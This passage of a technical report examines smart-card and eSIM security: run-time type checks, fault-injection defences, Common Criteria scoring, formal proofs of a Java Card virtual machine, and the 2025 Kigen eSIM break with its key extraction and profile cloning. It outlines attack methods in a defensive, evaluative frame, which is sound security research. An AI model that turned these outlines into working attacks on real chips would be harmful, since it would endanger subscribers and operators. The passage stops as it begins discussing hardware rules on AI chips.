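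Oracle's *Class SensitiveArrays* describes a similar aid for stored data. The card keeps an integrity code for the array and checks it automatically before every change, but not before a read, so a developer who stores a spending limit in such an array must request the check before relying on the limit. For an array of references, the code covers the references but not the objects they point to. Support for these arrays is optional, so an applet that must run on many makers' chips cannot count on them.

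### Switching on checks after an attack

Most cards are never attacked, but their owners still wait for every check. Barbu and colleagues therefore propose running only the critical checks until the card detects an attack, and all of them afterwards. They describe three versions. The figures are for the wallet's decision and come from counting instructions, not from timing a card.

| Version | Bytes added to the applet | Who has to change what |
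|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests, always on | 30 | Developer changes the applet |
| New security instructions that the card ignores until an attack | 13 | A tool changes the applet; maker changes the virtual machine |
| Markers around the developer's own extra tests | 36 | Developer changes the applet; maker changes the virtual machine |
| Two versions of each sensitive instruction | 0 | Maker changes the virtual machine |

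With the last version, ordinary applets run unchanged and benefit even if their developers know nothing about faults. But the virtual machine is larger, and the card has to test before every instruction whether it has detected an attack. For a credit operation of n instructions, the researchers estimate that this version adds 2 × (3 + n) simple processor comparisons. If a comparison takes 2 clock cycles and a bytecode instruction takes 50, these comparisons take as long as the permanent tests when n is 72. In code with longer stretches between sensitive decisions, leaving the tests on would be faster.

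The security argument depends on the attacker failing a few times first. Attackers usually do fail on the first card, but they could practise on cards bought for the purpose and then break the victim's card on the first attempt, before the extra checks turn on. The card also has to record that it detected an attack, and the attacker may cut the power before the write finishes, as Ledger Donjon did. The checks that protect keys and PINs should therefore always be on, and only those for less important data should wait until the card detects an attack.

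Lackner and colleagues suggest also choosing the level of checking by applet, with fewer checks for applets signed by a service provider. This seems unwise for type and bounds checks, because a signature does not change how an applet behaves under a laser. PhiAttack also showed that an applet can pass the verifier and still be ill-typed on the card.

### Run-time checks or verification

Mostowski and Poll thought run-time type checks were probably more robust than verification, and later findings fit that view. A run-time check catches a wrong type whether it came from an edited file, a false export file, an error in the card's software or a laser. A verifier reliably catches only wrong types that come from edited files. Mostowski and Poll also noticed no considerable difference in speed between the cards they tested, although they cautioned that the hardware could have hidden any slowdown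 from the checks.

Run-time designs light enough for a card check less than a verifier does. A card that tracks only two types cannot distinguish a PIN object from an array, which a verifier can do. A verifier also examines paths that a test might never reach, and rejects the applet before it is on the card. A run-time check may stop the applet in the middle of a payment, possibly years after it was installed. The check can also be wrong, as the contest simulator's incomplete test for byte arrays showed.

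The evidence therefore favours using both bytecode verification and run-time checks, with the checks designed to assume that ill-typed code will sometimes run. For a new chip, hardware tags on the stack and local variables are worth 6% more running time, provided that the virtual machine also checks fields, object sizes and owners, and keeps headers out of reach with a checksum on each. On an existing chip, separate stacks are the faster way to keep numbers in the stack and local variables from being used as references. If even that is too slow, the maker should keep the table of references and the checks on size and owner, because they directly protect other parties' keys.

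Decisions such as accepting a PIN or an update need separate protection, since a fault can reverse them without breaking any of these rules. The maker should protect each decision with two checks that read the data separately, with a fresh random delay before each. The card should also keep a count of detected faults and update it before the sensitive operation begins. If the card waits until it detects a fault, the attacker can cut the power before the count changes.

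## Certifying the card and proving its virtual machine correct

A bank or mobile operator that buys a secure element usually cannot see which run-time checks its maker built in. It relies on a laboratory that had the design documents, the source code and a laser bench, and on the certificate that a government agency or industry body then issued. Most of these evaluations follow the Common Criteria, and they test cards against very capable attackers. But the rules for Java Card are based on the assumption that every applet has been verified, so a buyer may learn little from the certificate about how the card handles unverified applets.

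### From protection profile to certificate

A protection profile sets out what any product of a given kind should protect, and against whom. The maker writes a security target, which adapts one or more profiles to a particular product. IDEMIA's *Public Security Target DAKOTA IOT V1.1 Phase 2 on SCE900U* (2025), written for an eSIM chip, draws on the profiles for Java Card and for eSIM chips. It lists the assets, the threats to them and the assumptions about how people will use the chip. It also divides the security objectives between the chip and its surroundings, which the Common Criteria call the operational environment. The laboratory tests only the chip's share, so the card can pass even if nobody performs the tasks assigned to the environment.

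The chip and its software often come from different companies, so laboratories evaluate them in layers. ANSSI (2026) gives an example in its certification report on MultiApp V5.0, a Java Card virtual machine from the French company Thales. Germany's cybersecurity agency had already certified the Infineon chip underneath. The laboratory, CEA-Leti in Grenoble, reused those results and checked that adding the software introduced no new weakness. A certificate for the chip alone gives no assurance about the software, as Farhadi and Lanet had shown by breaking a development card.

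For eSIM chips, GSMA also requires a security audit of the production site and a functional test. A chip that passes everything gets a digital certificate, which it needs to communicate with profile servers. The figures in GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025) show that software evaluation took longer to become established than hardware evaluation. Makers declared 116 eSIM chips for consumer devices between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 107 had certified hardware. For the software:

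- 24 had no declared security evaluation, which GSMA stopped allowing in 2019;
- 47 used an interim method that GSMA withdrew in 2023;
- 45 used one of the three routes that GSMA still accepts, which are the Common Criteria, its own eSA scheme and the European Union's EUCC scheme.

A certificate also has an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which mainly describes how much evidence the maker supplied and how rigorously the laboratory examined it. People often read it as a measure of how hard the product is to break, but resistance to attack has its own scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5. *Comparing certificates*, on the sec-certs website, sets an NXP Java Card with eSIM functions, certified at EAL4+, beside Thales's virtual machine, certified at EAL7. Both have AVA_VAN.5. The plus sign means that NXP added some requirements from higher levels, including AVA_VAN.5. The laboratories therefore had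 to look for attacks of the same difficulty on both products. The EAL7 product differs mainly in having a mathematical model of its security policy and far more detailed design evidence.

### Scoring an attack

At AVA_VAN.5, the evaluators search methodically for weaknesses and try to exploit them on real samples. Almost any card will break if the attacker has enough time and money, so the evaluators score the effort each successful attack took. They give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, equipment and the number of sample cards. They score finding the attack separately from repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. The card passes if every attack they found scores at least the number of points that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

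Laboratories take the points from a guide written for smart cards. The evaluation of MultiApp V5.0 used version 3.2.1 of the guide, from February 2024. ANSSI describes the guide's scale as stricter than the default one for other products, such as ordinary software.

Dubreuil's attack on an object with 255 fields shows how the scoring works. The evaluator loads a verified applet, fires a laser while the card reads a field, and gets a reference of the wrong type. The points below and the pass mark of 30 are invented to show the arithmetic, not taken from the guide.

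| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | 3 | 1 |
| Sample cards | 2 | 1 |
| Equipment | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 13 |

The two columns add up to 32 points, so the card passes. Suppose somebody then publishes a similar applet and the laser settings for this chip. If the score for the time needed to find the attack falls from 4 to 2 and the score for expertise falls from 5 to 3, the total drops to 28 and the same card fails.

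Run-time defences help a card pass certification by adding points to the difficulty rating of an attack. Random delays lengthen the search for the right moment to inject a fault, and a card that stops working after 256 detected faults forces the attacker to buy more samples. A second independent check may require a second laser. Keeping the design secret also earns points, which may be one reason makers seldom document their checks.

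A pass therefore means that, by a certain date, the laboratory had found no attack below a certain level of difficulty. In MultiApp V5.0, the laboratory found cryptographic mechanisms that did not follow the rules of ANSSI, the French agency, but found no way for an attacker of the chosen strength to exploit them. ANSSI's certificates are valid for five years, and its reports warn that a certified product may still have exploitable weaknesses.

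### Verification as somebody else's duty

Sun's *Java Card Protection Profile Collection* (2006) called the firewall and bytecode verification the two cornerstones of the platform's security. Thales' security target, *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine* (2025), explains why verification is needed. Most virtual machines do not perform all the necessary checks while an applet runs, mainly because cards lack memory and processing power. Thales therefore assumes that each file has been verified off the card.

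In Common Criteria terms, bytecode verification is both an assumption and an objective for the operational environment. Both entries appear in NXP's EAL4+ security target and in the one for Thales's EAL7 virtual machine, so a higher assurance level does not remove the assumption. Another sec-certs comparison shows both entries in the security target for TEQS, another Thales product, at EAL4+.

If an evaluator doing penetration testing loads an ill-typed applet directly and reads another applet's keys, the card has not failed, because the evaluator broke the security target's assumption that applets are verified before loading. If the evaluator instead loads a verified applet and uses a laser to make it behave in the same ill-typed way, the attack counts. A card with no type checks can therefore pass if the fault is difficult enough to produce, even though anyone who can load an unverified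 applet can read its keys without a laser.

In its report on MultiApp V5.1, ANSSI (2026) requires that developers of all future applets follow Thales's development guide, that verification authorities apply the same guide, and that protection of applet loading be switched on. If these conditions are met, the certificate remains valid when new applets are added. This division of work suits a bank that issues its own cards better than an operator that shares an eSIM chip with others.

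Gowdiak asked GSMA in June 2025 how the Kigen chip he had broken could have passed certification. According to the exchange that Security Explorations published, GSMA's staff replied on 27 June that the vulnerabilities were outside the scope of the initial programme and that GSMA was reconsidering that scope. They gave the same answer when he asked whether chips certified at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 were immune to the Java Card weaknesses he had reported in 2019. They had not yet decided whether chips with existing certificates needed a new evaluation.

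The answer is consistent with the protection profiles, but it does little to reassure an operator, who would expect the highest level of penetration testing to include a software attack that needs no laboratory equipment. GSMA's scheme was also the obvious place to catch the problem, because it is compulsory for manufacturers. The security certificate lasts five years, but GSMA based the lifetime of the manufacturer's digital certificate on how long devices stay in use. Profile servers can therefore keep accepting a chip long after its security evaluation has expired, unless GSMA revokes the manufacturer's certificate.

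### What GSMA published in 2026

GSMA has since written a requirement that addresses the gap directly. SGP.27, published on 17 July 2026, is an add-on to the protection profile for eSIM chips. GSMA's *Understanding the Protection Profile Module with Security Enhancements* (2026) explains that it treats an unverified applet as a threat the chip must withstand. Its main objective, called O.ISOLATION, sets these limits:

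- an applet in one operator's profile cannot reach another operator's profile;
- no applet can reach the platform's protected data;
- an applet outside a profile cannot interfere with the profile's contents;
- any exception requires an interface that somebody provided on purpose.

The chip has to enforce these limits while applets run, including against attempts to execute unauthorised code or bypass access controls. If an evaluator then gets an ill-typed applet to read another operator's keys, the product is at fault, and the maker can no longer blame a missing verifier.

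SGP.27 does not require full type safety. Each operator remains responsible for the applets in its own profile, so an ill-typed loyalty applet may still damage a payment applet from the same operator. The requirement is close to memory safety, a weaker guarantee, but applied between profiles instead of between applets. This seems a sensible compromise because it protects parties who have no contract with one another and lets makers choose lighter checks.

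GSMA presents the module as an addition to verification and a way for manufacturers to demonstrate stronger isolation, but does not call it compulsory. The compliance process determines whether a manufacturer needs the module to sell a chip. GSMA reissued that process on the same day but kept the previous version in force. An operator should look for SGP.27 by name in a chip's security target, because a certificate under the older profile alone is no evidence of this protection.

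It is less clear whether bytecode verification itself is now mandatory. The press reported in 2025 that GSMA's next specifications would require it. GSMA's official list, *eSIM Consumer and IoT Specifications*, gives 24 April 2026 as the publication date of SGP.22 v2.7, the technical specification for consumer eSIMs. Neither the list nor GSMA's September article states that v2.7 makes verification mandatory, and the article still refers to stakeholders with different approaches to it. Citing v2.7 as proof that a chip's applets have passed a verifier would require first checking its text for who must verify them and where.

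Even a strict rule in v2.7 would not reach every new chip at once, because GSMA still lists versions 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6.1 and 3.1 as active. Makers can build products to these older versions and use them as evidence of compliance, although verification is only a recommendation in all of them. Version 2.5 was the most common choice in 2025, with 32 product declarations.

### Proving the C code of a virtual machine

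A proof can cover every program that might run on a card, provided that its assumptions hold, whereas a laboratory can test only some of them. Card makers have long pursued such proofs. Gemalto (2007), which Thales later bought, announced the first smart card certificate with formal assurances from EAL7, for a Java Card that was otherwise certified at EAL4.

Adel Djoudi, Martin Hána and Nikolai Kosmatov published a proof about Thales's virtual machine in 2021. They used Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. Djoudi and Kosmatov describe how the work developed in *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C* (2024).

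Casset and Lanet had refined a specification into code, whereas Thales wrote its specification as annotations in the C source. Each function has a contract that states what must be true when the function starts and what it guarantees when it ends. Frama-C turns the contract and the code into logical statements called proof obligations, which automatic provers then try to establish. Frama-C handles each function separately, and where one function calls another, it relies on the called function's contract.

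The presentation includes a simplified example, the function that stores a reference in an array. In words, its contract is as follows:

```
Assumed without proof:  the reference to be stored is valid or null
Required at the start:  objects are laid out correctly in memory
Guaranteed at the end:  objects are still laid out correctly
                        no object's header has changed
```

"Laid out correctly" means, among other things, that headers and data stay within their own memory areas and do not overlap. The function first calls the firewall to check whether the applet may write to the array, and returns without writing if it may not. Thales extends the proof of such properties up to the main loop of the virtual machine, which fetches and executes one instruction after another. If every instruction preserves them, they hold however long the applet runs.

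The properties that matter most to a card's users, such as the rule that only an object's owner may read or write its data, concern the whole program. An engineer would have to repeat such a rule everywhere the code reads or writes memory, so Thales uses a tool, MetAcsl, to do it. For an integrity rule, the tool inserts a check at each write that the protected data is not being written. For a confidentiality rule, it inserts a similar check at each read. Once the provers have established every check, the rule holds throughout the code.

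By 2024 the work had reached the following size.

| Part of the work | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,000 lines in 400 functions |
| Annotations written by hand | 40,000 lines |
| Annotations generated from 50 general rules | 700,000 lines |
| Annotations generated to exclude run-time errors | 5,000 lines |
| Proof obligations | 80,000 |
| Time to run the whole proof again | 5 hours |

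The engineers wrote five lines of annotation for every line of code. Frama-C's simplifier proved 80% of the proof obligations, and other automatic provers proved 19%. The remaining 1%, about a thousand, needed scripts written by the engineers, which Djoudi and Kosmatov call costly. The proof runs in five hours, so repeating it after each code change is practical, but someone must still repair any annotations and scripts the change breaks.

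Working on the source code means the evaluator does not have to check that several increasingly detailed models agree with one another. Thales still had to rewrite some of the code because the tools have difficulty with C features such as union types and function pointers. An evaluator should therefore ask how the code in the proof differs from the code in the product. The proof also covers only the C code, so a compiler error could introduce a flaw into the machine code that the proof would not reveal.

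### What the EAL7 certificates cover

ANSSI certified the virtual machines of MultiApp V5.0 and V5.1 at EAL7, the highest level, in February 2026. The V5.0 virtual machine had been certified before, as sec-certs has a French certification report on it from October 2022. The 2026 certificates probably rest on later versions of the Frama-C proof, since Djoudi and Kosmatov describe using the method in evaluations with the same laboratory and agency.

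ANSSI states that the EAL7 evaluation of V5.1 covers only the interpreter, the small part of the product that executes bytecode. The wider platform, with its loader and libraries, has EAL6 with one added requirement, under a separate certificate that sec-certs dates to the same month. Neither EAL7 certificate claims conformity with a protection profile. Thales explains that its security target for the V5.1 virtual machine keeps only some of the Java Card profile's requirements, while the security target for the full platform conforms to it.

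Comparing the V5.1 target with the attacks in earlier sections shows what the EAL7 claim is worth against each.

| Attack | Within the EAL7 claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A verified applet uses ordinary instructions to reach an object it does not own | Yes | The target keeps the firewall's access rules |
| An applet that never passed a verifier uses a number as a reference | No | The target assumes off-card verification |
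| A cancelled transaction leaves behind a usable reference | No | The target drops the requirements on rollback and aborted transactions |
| The linker accepts a false method address | No | The target lists only the interpreter as evaluated |
| A library function accepts the wrong kind of object | No | The operating system and libraries are outside the target |
| A laser makes the processor skip an instruction | No | The target promises correct execution only "in absence of perturbations" |

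Most of the "no" entries are left to the platform's own evaluation, which has less formal evidence behind it but still includes penetration testing. The unverified applet is the exception, because the Java Card profile also assumes, for the whole platform, that applets have been verified. A buyer who sees only "EAL7" could easily think the proof rules out Gowdiak's attack, when it actually assumes that there is no ill-typed code.

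The proof is still valuable. Mostowski and Poll tested the firewall on five cards in 2008, and four deviated from its specification. A proof of this kind should expose such errors before the card is on sale. It also narrows the evaluator's search, since a verified applet that breaks isolation on a card with a proven virtual machine has most likely done so through the linker, a library or a fault.

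Signatories to a European agreement recognise smart card certificates up to EAL7, but the worldwide Common Criteria agreement covers them only up to EAL2. An authority outside the European agreement therefore need not accept the more demanding part of the evaluation. A later patch to the product would require at least formal maintenance of the certificate.

Run-time checks could make the proof stronger. The interpreter does not check a reference before storing it, so the contract for that operation assumes the reference is valid. If the interpreter looked up every reference in a table and rejected those it did not find, the engineers could prove validity from the code, and the guarantee would extend to unverified applets. The lookup would slow the card and add code that must be proved correct. For a chip that takes programs from hundreds of parties, adding this check is probably a better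 use of effort than proving more properties that hold only for verified applets.

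## Recovering after a break: the Kigen eSIM chip

Certification cannot rule out a break, so a maker needs a way to repair chips already in use. The most fully documented public case involves Kigen, which writes operating systems for eSIM chips. According to The Hacker News, Kigen said it had enabled more than two billion SIMs in connected devices by December 2020. Adam Gowdiak's company, Security Explorations, broke the security of one of Kigen's chips in 2025 and has followed the repairs since. The two companies soon fell out, and much of the evidence comes from Security Explorations alone, so it matters which of its findings others have confirmed.

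### The warning in 2019

In March 2019 Security Explorations reported 18 flaws in Oracle's reference implementation of Java Card. By April it had found 34, several of them in SIM cards from Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle, Gemalto Downplay Java Card Vulnerabilities*.

Security Explorations' *Security Vulnerability Notice SE-2019-01-ORACLE* (2019) describes an incomplete check on byte arrays, the flaw that later mattered most. KITCTF exploited it in Oracle's simulator at the 2023 contest. Some of Oracle's array-copying library functions also accepted an ordinary object as an array. Others in the same software checked for this, so the resources needed for the check are unlikely to have been the obstacle.

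None of the test applets could pass Oracle's off-card verifier. Oracle cited this in its reply and repeated its usual point that the reference implementation is not for production. When Security Explorations asked whether licensees used that code in real products, Oracle said only that it could not assess other companies' products.

Gemalto replied that its products did not use Oracle's implementation and that an attacker would first have to load a malicious applet. The second point was fair for cards whose loading keys are secret. But Security Explorations then reported that an application preinstalled on one Gemalto SIM let anyone load applet code over the air without authentication. If that is right, the keys gave no protection on that card. The researchers' first report had attributed one flaw to the wrong card model, which weakened their case, and they corrected the error on 15 April.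 They still don't know whether Gemalto fixed the other model, because in 2023 a supplier refused to sell the card to a security company.

Kigen later told Security Explorations that its team had never heard of the 2019 findings, but Security Explorations says it contacted Kigen through a web form in November 2020. Oracle and Gemalto had also publicly treated the flaws as irrelevant to products, so other makers had little reason to check their own virtual machines for these flaws.

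### From a published key to the chip's identity

Laboratories test a phone's radio with a test profile, an artificial subscription that GSMA defines in its TS.48 specification. *TS.48 v7.1 Generic eUICC Test Profile for Device Testing* explains that manufacturers keep this profile on the chip permanently so that laboratories need no special hardware. Up to version 6, the specification included the profile's loading keys, so anyone who could activate the profile on a chip could install an applet there without running a verifier.

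Security Explorations began work in July 2024 and needed about eight months. Its applet reversed the 2019 confusion, in which an object had passed as an array, by making an array pass as an object. When an instruction read or wrote a field, Kigen's virtual machine did not check that the reference led to an object with such a field. The chip stored an array's length where an object would have a field, so the applet could change the length of its own array. The ordinary bounds check then no longer kept the applet within the array's original bounds.

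The researchers used this access to extract the private key behind the certificate that identifies the chip to profile servers. On 17 March 2025 they sent Kigen a cryptographic proof that they had the key, and Kigen confirmed it three days later. Kigen paid them $30,000 in return for 90 days of silence.

Security Explorations lists 13 defences that it found on the chip or that the chip was supposed to have. It has not published the full method, so the reasons in the right-hand column are inferences.

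| Defence | Likely reason it did not prevent the attack |
|---|---|
| Certification at EAL4 or EAL5 | The evaluation assumed verified applets |
| Tamper-resistant silicon with a hardware key for stored secrets | The chip's software can use the secrets, and the attacker gained its access |
| Countermeasures against fault injection and side-channel measurement | The attack used only software |
| Java Card's type rules and run-time mechanisms | Nobody had verified the applet |
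| Extra checks against illegal casts | They were incomplete |
| Translation of references through a table | The reference to the array was genuine |
| Validity checks on references | The same |
| Applet firewall | The applet owned the array |
| Isolation between eSIM profiles | It depended on the same memory limits |
| Separate stacks for Java and machine code | The confused array was not on a stack |
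| Non-executable stack memory | Reading data does not require running code from the stack |
| Repeated checks on sensitive system structures | Unknown |
| Some protection of the order of execution | The applet's instructions ran in their intended order |

Several of these are defences a designer should want, but they failed together because they relied on the array's length, which an applet could change.

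The researchers also used a test profile's published keys to load their applet onto the Giesecke+Devrient chip. That chip withstood the same sequence because it stored array lengths where no object field could overlap them. The researchers had suggested a similar arrangement to Kigen.

### How one stolen key affected other companies

Once they had the private key, the researchers no longer needed the chip. They copied its identity into a PC program that posed as an eSIM chip and requested profiles.

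A profile server encrypts each profile for the chip that requests it. Since the program held the chip's key, it could decrypt the profiles. Security Explorations reports that it obtained and decrypted profiles from operators including AT&T, Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile and T-Mobile, some of which came through servers run by the card makers IDEMIA and Thales. The profiles contained the secret keys that identify a subscriber to the network, the keys for remote management and sometimes applets. Only T-Mobile USA asked for the chip's number before activating a subscription. No server appeared to detect that one chip was collecting subscriptions from operators in many countries.

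GSMA's *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol*, a response to earlier academic research, had already pointed to certification as the way to reduce the risk of a compromised chip. But the servers seem to have had no second check when a certified chip failed.

The researchers also added an applet to one of the profiles and installed the modified profile on another chip, where calls and messages worked as usual. They say operators currently have no way to detect such a change.

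On 4 July they tested what a copied subscription could do. They put the same Orange Poland profile on two chips, in two Samsung phones:

1. With only the first phone on, it made and received calls and messages normally.
2. When they turned on the second phone, calls and messages went there instead, and the first phone received none.
3. After they turned off the second phone and reconnected the first to the network, the first worked again. It never received the messages that had gone to the second, because the network had recorded them as delivered.

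They report that the copy could also be used against Gmail accounts, which can rely on codes sent by text message. The owner's one clue in this test would have been that the main SIM card still received copies of the messages, because Orange had sold the eSIM as a mirror of the subscriber's main number.

The evidence for these results on servers and cloning is the researchers' own account, supported by screenshots and sample output. The researchers used only subscriptions they had bought. Attacking a stranger would be harder because a server ties a profile to the first chip that requests it, so an attacker would have to put a hostile applet on the victim's chip or request the profile before the victim did. Security Explorations thought requesting it first might work if a server used predictable profile identifiers, but did not try this because a successful guess would have taken someone's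 subscription.

### Which chips were vulnerable

In its 9 July security bulletin, *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025), Kigen said the attacker needs physical access to the chip and publicly known keys. It said most eSIM chips are not vulnerable, because many cannot be forced into test mode or have no exposed keys. The company later told The Hacker News that a chip with its test profile active is not connected to a mobile network. It said the attack affected one product variant meant for development use.

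This correctly describes what limits an outsider. The researchers had physical access to the chip and only simulated delivery over the air. Neither they nor Kigen has reported an attack on a real customer. Speaking for the industry association TCA in December 2025, Veneroso said that nobody had identified direct consequences for most eSIM chips on the market.

But the limits concern how the applet gets onto the chip, and anyone who already has loading keys does not need the test profile. GSMA's *Application Note Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) acknowledges that the same problem would exist with any profile whose keys the attacker knows. In Security Explorations' *Comprion Statement* (2025), Comprion, which supplies test profiles and took part in GSMA's analysis, calls the root cause a weakness of the Java Card platform that an attacker can exploit through any kind of profile.

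Kigen assumed the attacker needed physical access and gave a base severity score of 7.1 out of 10. Security Explorations calculated 9.1 for an attacker who has the keys and works over the network. An operator deciding how urgently to act should use the higher score if other companies can load applets onto the same chips.

The number of vulnerable chips from other makers is unknown. Security Explorations has not tested the eSIM chips in phones from the major brands. In April 2025 it asked the chip maker NXP whether NXP's products were immune to the 2019 flaws, and it says it received no answer. It also sent Samsung three reports. Samsung replied that they showed no practical security impact and that the chip makers would have to verify one of them, according to Security Explorations' *Samsung Evaluation of the Reportes eUICC Issues* (2025). Neither exchange shows whether a phone's built-in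 chip would resist the attack.

### The type checks and the patch

Kigen had already tried to stop ill-typed code by putting checks in almost all of its virtual machine's roughly 180 bytecode instructions. The checks were meant to prevent an applet from using a number as a reference or a reference as a number. On 30 March 2025 Security Explorations sent Kigen a report of more than 100 places where they failed. Nobody else has published a review of these failures, but the researchers give three specific causes.

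The checks tracked only the type of the top stack entry. An instruction that writes a field takes a value from the top and an object reference from the entry below, so checking only the top leaves the reference unchecked. The checks also did not properly follow the different paths through a method. They included a universal type that counted as both a number and a reference, which let an applet use a value of uncertain type as either, whereas a verifier's type ⊤ prevents both uses.

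Tags on every stack entry and local variable, as in the prototypes of Lackner and colleagues, would have avoided the first two problems, since each tag stays with its value while the program runs. Even if these checks were perfect, they would not have stopped the attack on the array, because they only distinguish numbers from references. The chip also has to distinguish arrays from other objects or protect array lengths from attackers.

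Kigen's patch blocks applet installation in test profiles and changes the virtual machine to stop the specific attack route the researchers had described. Kigen said it had distributed the patch to all its customers and that it had reached millions of chips. Blocking installation is the more dependable measure because it works whatever flaws remain in the virtual machine. The security of ordinary subscriptions, however, still depends on the changes to the virtual machine, and Kigen's bulletin does not list the flaws those changes correct.

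No outsider has published a test of the patch. In July 2025 Security Explorations asked Kigen for the patch and instructions. Kigen replied that it gave patches only to customers, and offered to collect the researchers' cards, update them at its own site and send them back. The researchers rejected the offer because they wanted to use the same process as a customer. Kigen had a reasonable motive for restricting its patches, because comparing the old and new software can reveal the flaw. Accepting the offer would have let the researchers test the patched virtual machine, though not the process for delivering the patch.

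Customers could not easily tell whether they needed the patch. Kigen had identified the vulnerable version as ECu10.13, but the researchers found the same flaws in version ECu1029, on a card from the retailer 9eSIM. The day before the test, 9eSIM's support staff had told them that the card was not vulnerable. On the day of the test, 9eSIM informed customers that some of its cards were. That notice supports the finding that the problem extended beyond the version Kigen had named, although 9eSIM may have meant only the published keys. Kigen also decided not to request an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, arguing that it had notified more than 100 organisations directly. Phone owners and small retailers outside that group had no reliable list to check.

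### New test profiles and GSMA's advice

GSMA published version 7.0 of the test profile on 18 June 2025. It comes either without loading keys or with random, confidential ones, so outsiders can no longer look them up. This addresses the route the researchers used and does not depend on finding every error in a virtual machine. According to GSMA, a revision in January 2026 did not change the profile itself.

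However, a new specification does not change chips that already contain the old profile. Security Explorations could still use version 4 on 23 July, five weeks after version 7.0 came out. Comprion then refused to supply it again. This hindered testing, as the researchers complained, but a supplier can hardly keep distributing profiles with publicly known keys to live chips. A laboratory that needs to continue such tests should have samples reserved for them.

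GSMA's application note, AN-2025-07, covers the devices already in use. It advises that:

- whoever owns a profile must keep its loading keys confidential;
- device makers should remove test profiles of version 6 or earlier from commercial devices;
- end users should have no access to the device's test mode;
- chips for end users should not contain test certificates beside live ones;
- manufacturers should protect chips against vulnerabilities that third-party code can exploit.

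According to GSMA, the note, which also recommends bytecode verification, was still in force in July 2026. Its advice on keys is sound and easy to follow. The last recommendation addresses the fault in Kigen's virtual machine, but it lets the manufacturer choose the protection and specifies no test. GSMA's later SGP.27 module makes this recommendation a requirement that laboratories can evaluate.

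### A weakness in the repair mechanism

On 28 July 2025, Security Explorations reported another flaw to Kigen, in the way the chip updates its firmware. *Kigen eUICC issue (custom backdoor vs. FW update bug)* (2025) describes it as potentially more dangerous than the first, because an attacker could change the firmware without installing an applet. The attacker needs only physical access to the chip or the keys for remote management. The researchers later reported that they had overwritten firmware memory on a chip with data of their choice.

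The update mechanism relied on three symmetric keys stored in the firmware. A symmetric key both creates and checks the code that authenticates a message, so a chip that can check an update also contains the key an attacker needs to forge one. Anyone who reads the keys out of one chip can forge updates for every other chip with the same keys.

The researchers suggested the mechanism might be a deliberate backdoor, since it writes only limited amounts of data and can undo its changes. Both features would also be useful in an ordinary patching tool, so they are weak evidence of intent. The only evidence for the flaw itself is the researchers' own account. They say Kigen had not acknowledged their report more than four weeks later.

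If the finding is correct, an attacker who had taken the keys before the patch could install altered firmware afterwards, and that firmware could report that the chip was up to date. To recover from the first attack, the maker would therefore have to replace the update keys as well as the applet checks. The new keys would have to be delivered through a channel that the stolen keys do not give access to.

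In March 2026 Kigen announced that its eSIM products had passed GSMA's security certification and that customers could now patch them at scale. In the announcement, IoT Now's *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale* (2026), Kigen promises auditable records of repairs but does not mention the update keys. The certification came four months before GSMA published SGP.27, so it cannot show that the chips meet that module's isolation requirement. A buyer should ask Kigen about the update keys and whether the chips meet the isolation requirement.

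### Why nobody has revoked the certificates

A patched chip still has its old private key, and so does anyone who copied the key before the patch. Certificate expiry will not solve this soon, because the researchers found chip certificates valid for 100 years, and the one on the Giesecke+Devrient chip was valid for 7,984 years.

Each chip's certificate depends on its manufacturer's certificate, which depends on GSMA's root certificate. GSMA told Security Explorations in June 2025 that it had a mechanism and a process for revoking a manufacturer's certificate. Revocation can be used in two ways, and both have serious drawbacks when the same flaw affects millions of chips.

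Chips can be revoked one by one, so blocking the one identity that the researchers had demonstrated would have been easy. But nobody can tell which other chips an attacker may have secretly copied. To be safe, Kigen would have had to revoke every vulnerable chip, issue millions of new certificates and get each onto the right chip, and every profile server would have needed the list of old certificates.

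Revoking the manufacturer's certificate takes a single entry, but servers then reject all the chips that depend on it, even those that nobody has attacked. Suppose a maker has ten million such chips and gives 98% of them new identities first. Revocation would still leave 200,000 chips unable to download a subscription, perhaps in meters or cars that nobody visits for years. Subscriptions already on the chips should continue to work, because the network identifies them by their own keys. For the same reason, revocation does not disable a cloned subscription, so the operator has to cancel it and issue a new one.

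According to Security Explorations, the public revocation list that Kigen's certificate refers to was still empty on 14 June 2026, more than a year after Kigen learned of the attack. Individual operators may have blocked stolen identities on their own servers, which the list would not show. Orange reportedly began detecting suspicious connections and introduced one-time passwords for profile downloads. Such checks make a stolen identity less useful without disconnecting honest customers.

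### What to prepare before release

Most of these problems are much harder to solve once the chips are in use, so a designer should have the following ready before selling any.

1. Sign updates with a private key that stays with the maker, and put only the matching public key on the chip. Start-up code that no update can alter should check the signature and refuse older, vulnerable versions.
2. Give every chip its own secret keys. Security Explorations told Kigen that chips sold under different brands had one in common, which would let a break of one chip expose the others.
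3. Build in a way to suspend applet loading separately for test profiles, for one operator and for the whole chip. The maker can then stop further attacks while it is still writing the patch.
4. Reserve a signing key that the start-up code locks before any other software runs. After a patch, the start-up code can use it to certify a new identity. Without such a key, the maker cannot distinguish a repaired chip from a software copy of the old one.
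5. Divide the chips among several manufacturer certificates, by software version and production period. With ten million chips in 20 equal groups, revoking one certificate affects 500,000.
6. Agree with operators on how their servers will check a chip's number, flag an identity that requests profiles in an unusual pattern and replace subscriptions whose keys may have leaked.
7. Keep a public list of vulnerable versions, give owners a simple way to read the version on their chip, and supply patched samples to outside testers.
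8. Rehearse the whole recovery on chips in the field, in the order in which it has to happen: suspend loading, install the patch, issue new identities and only then revoke the old certificate. A new key on an unpatched chip is as easy to steal as the first. The rehearsal should measure how many chips complete each step, because the maker needs that number to decide when it can afford to revoke.

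## Applying the procedure to updatable rules on AI chips

Kigen had to repair chips already in use, but designers of AI chips with updatable rules can still prepare before deployment, because their main proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), is a research design with many details undecided.

### What the designers propose

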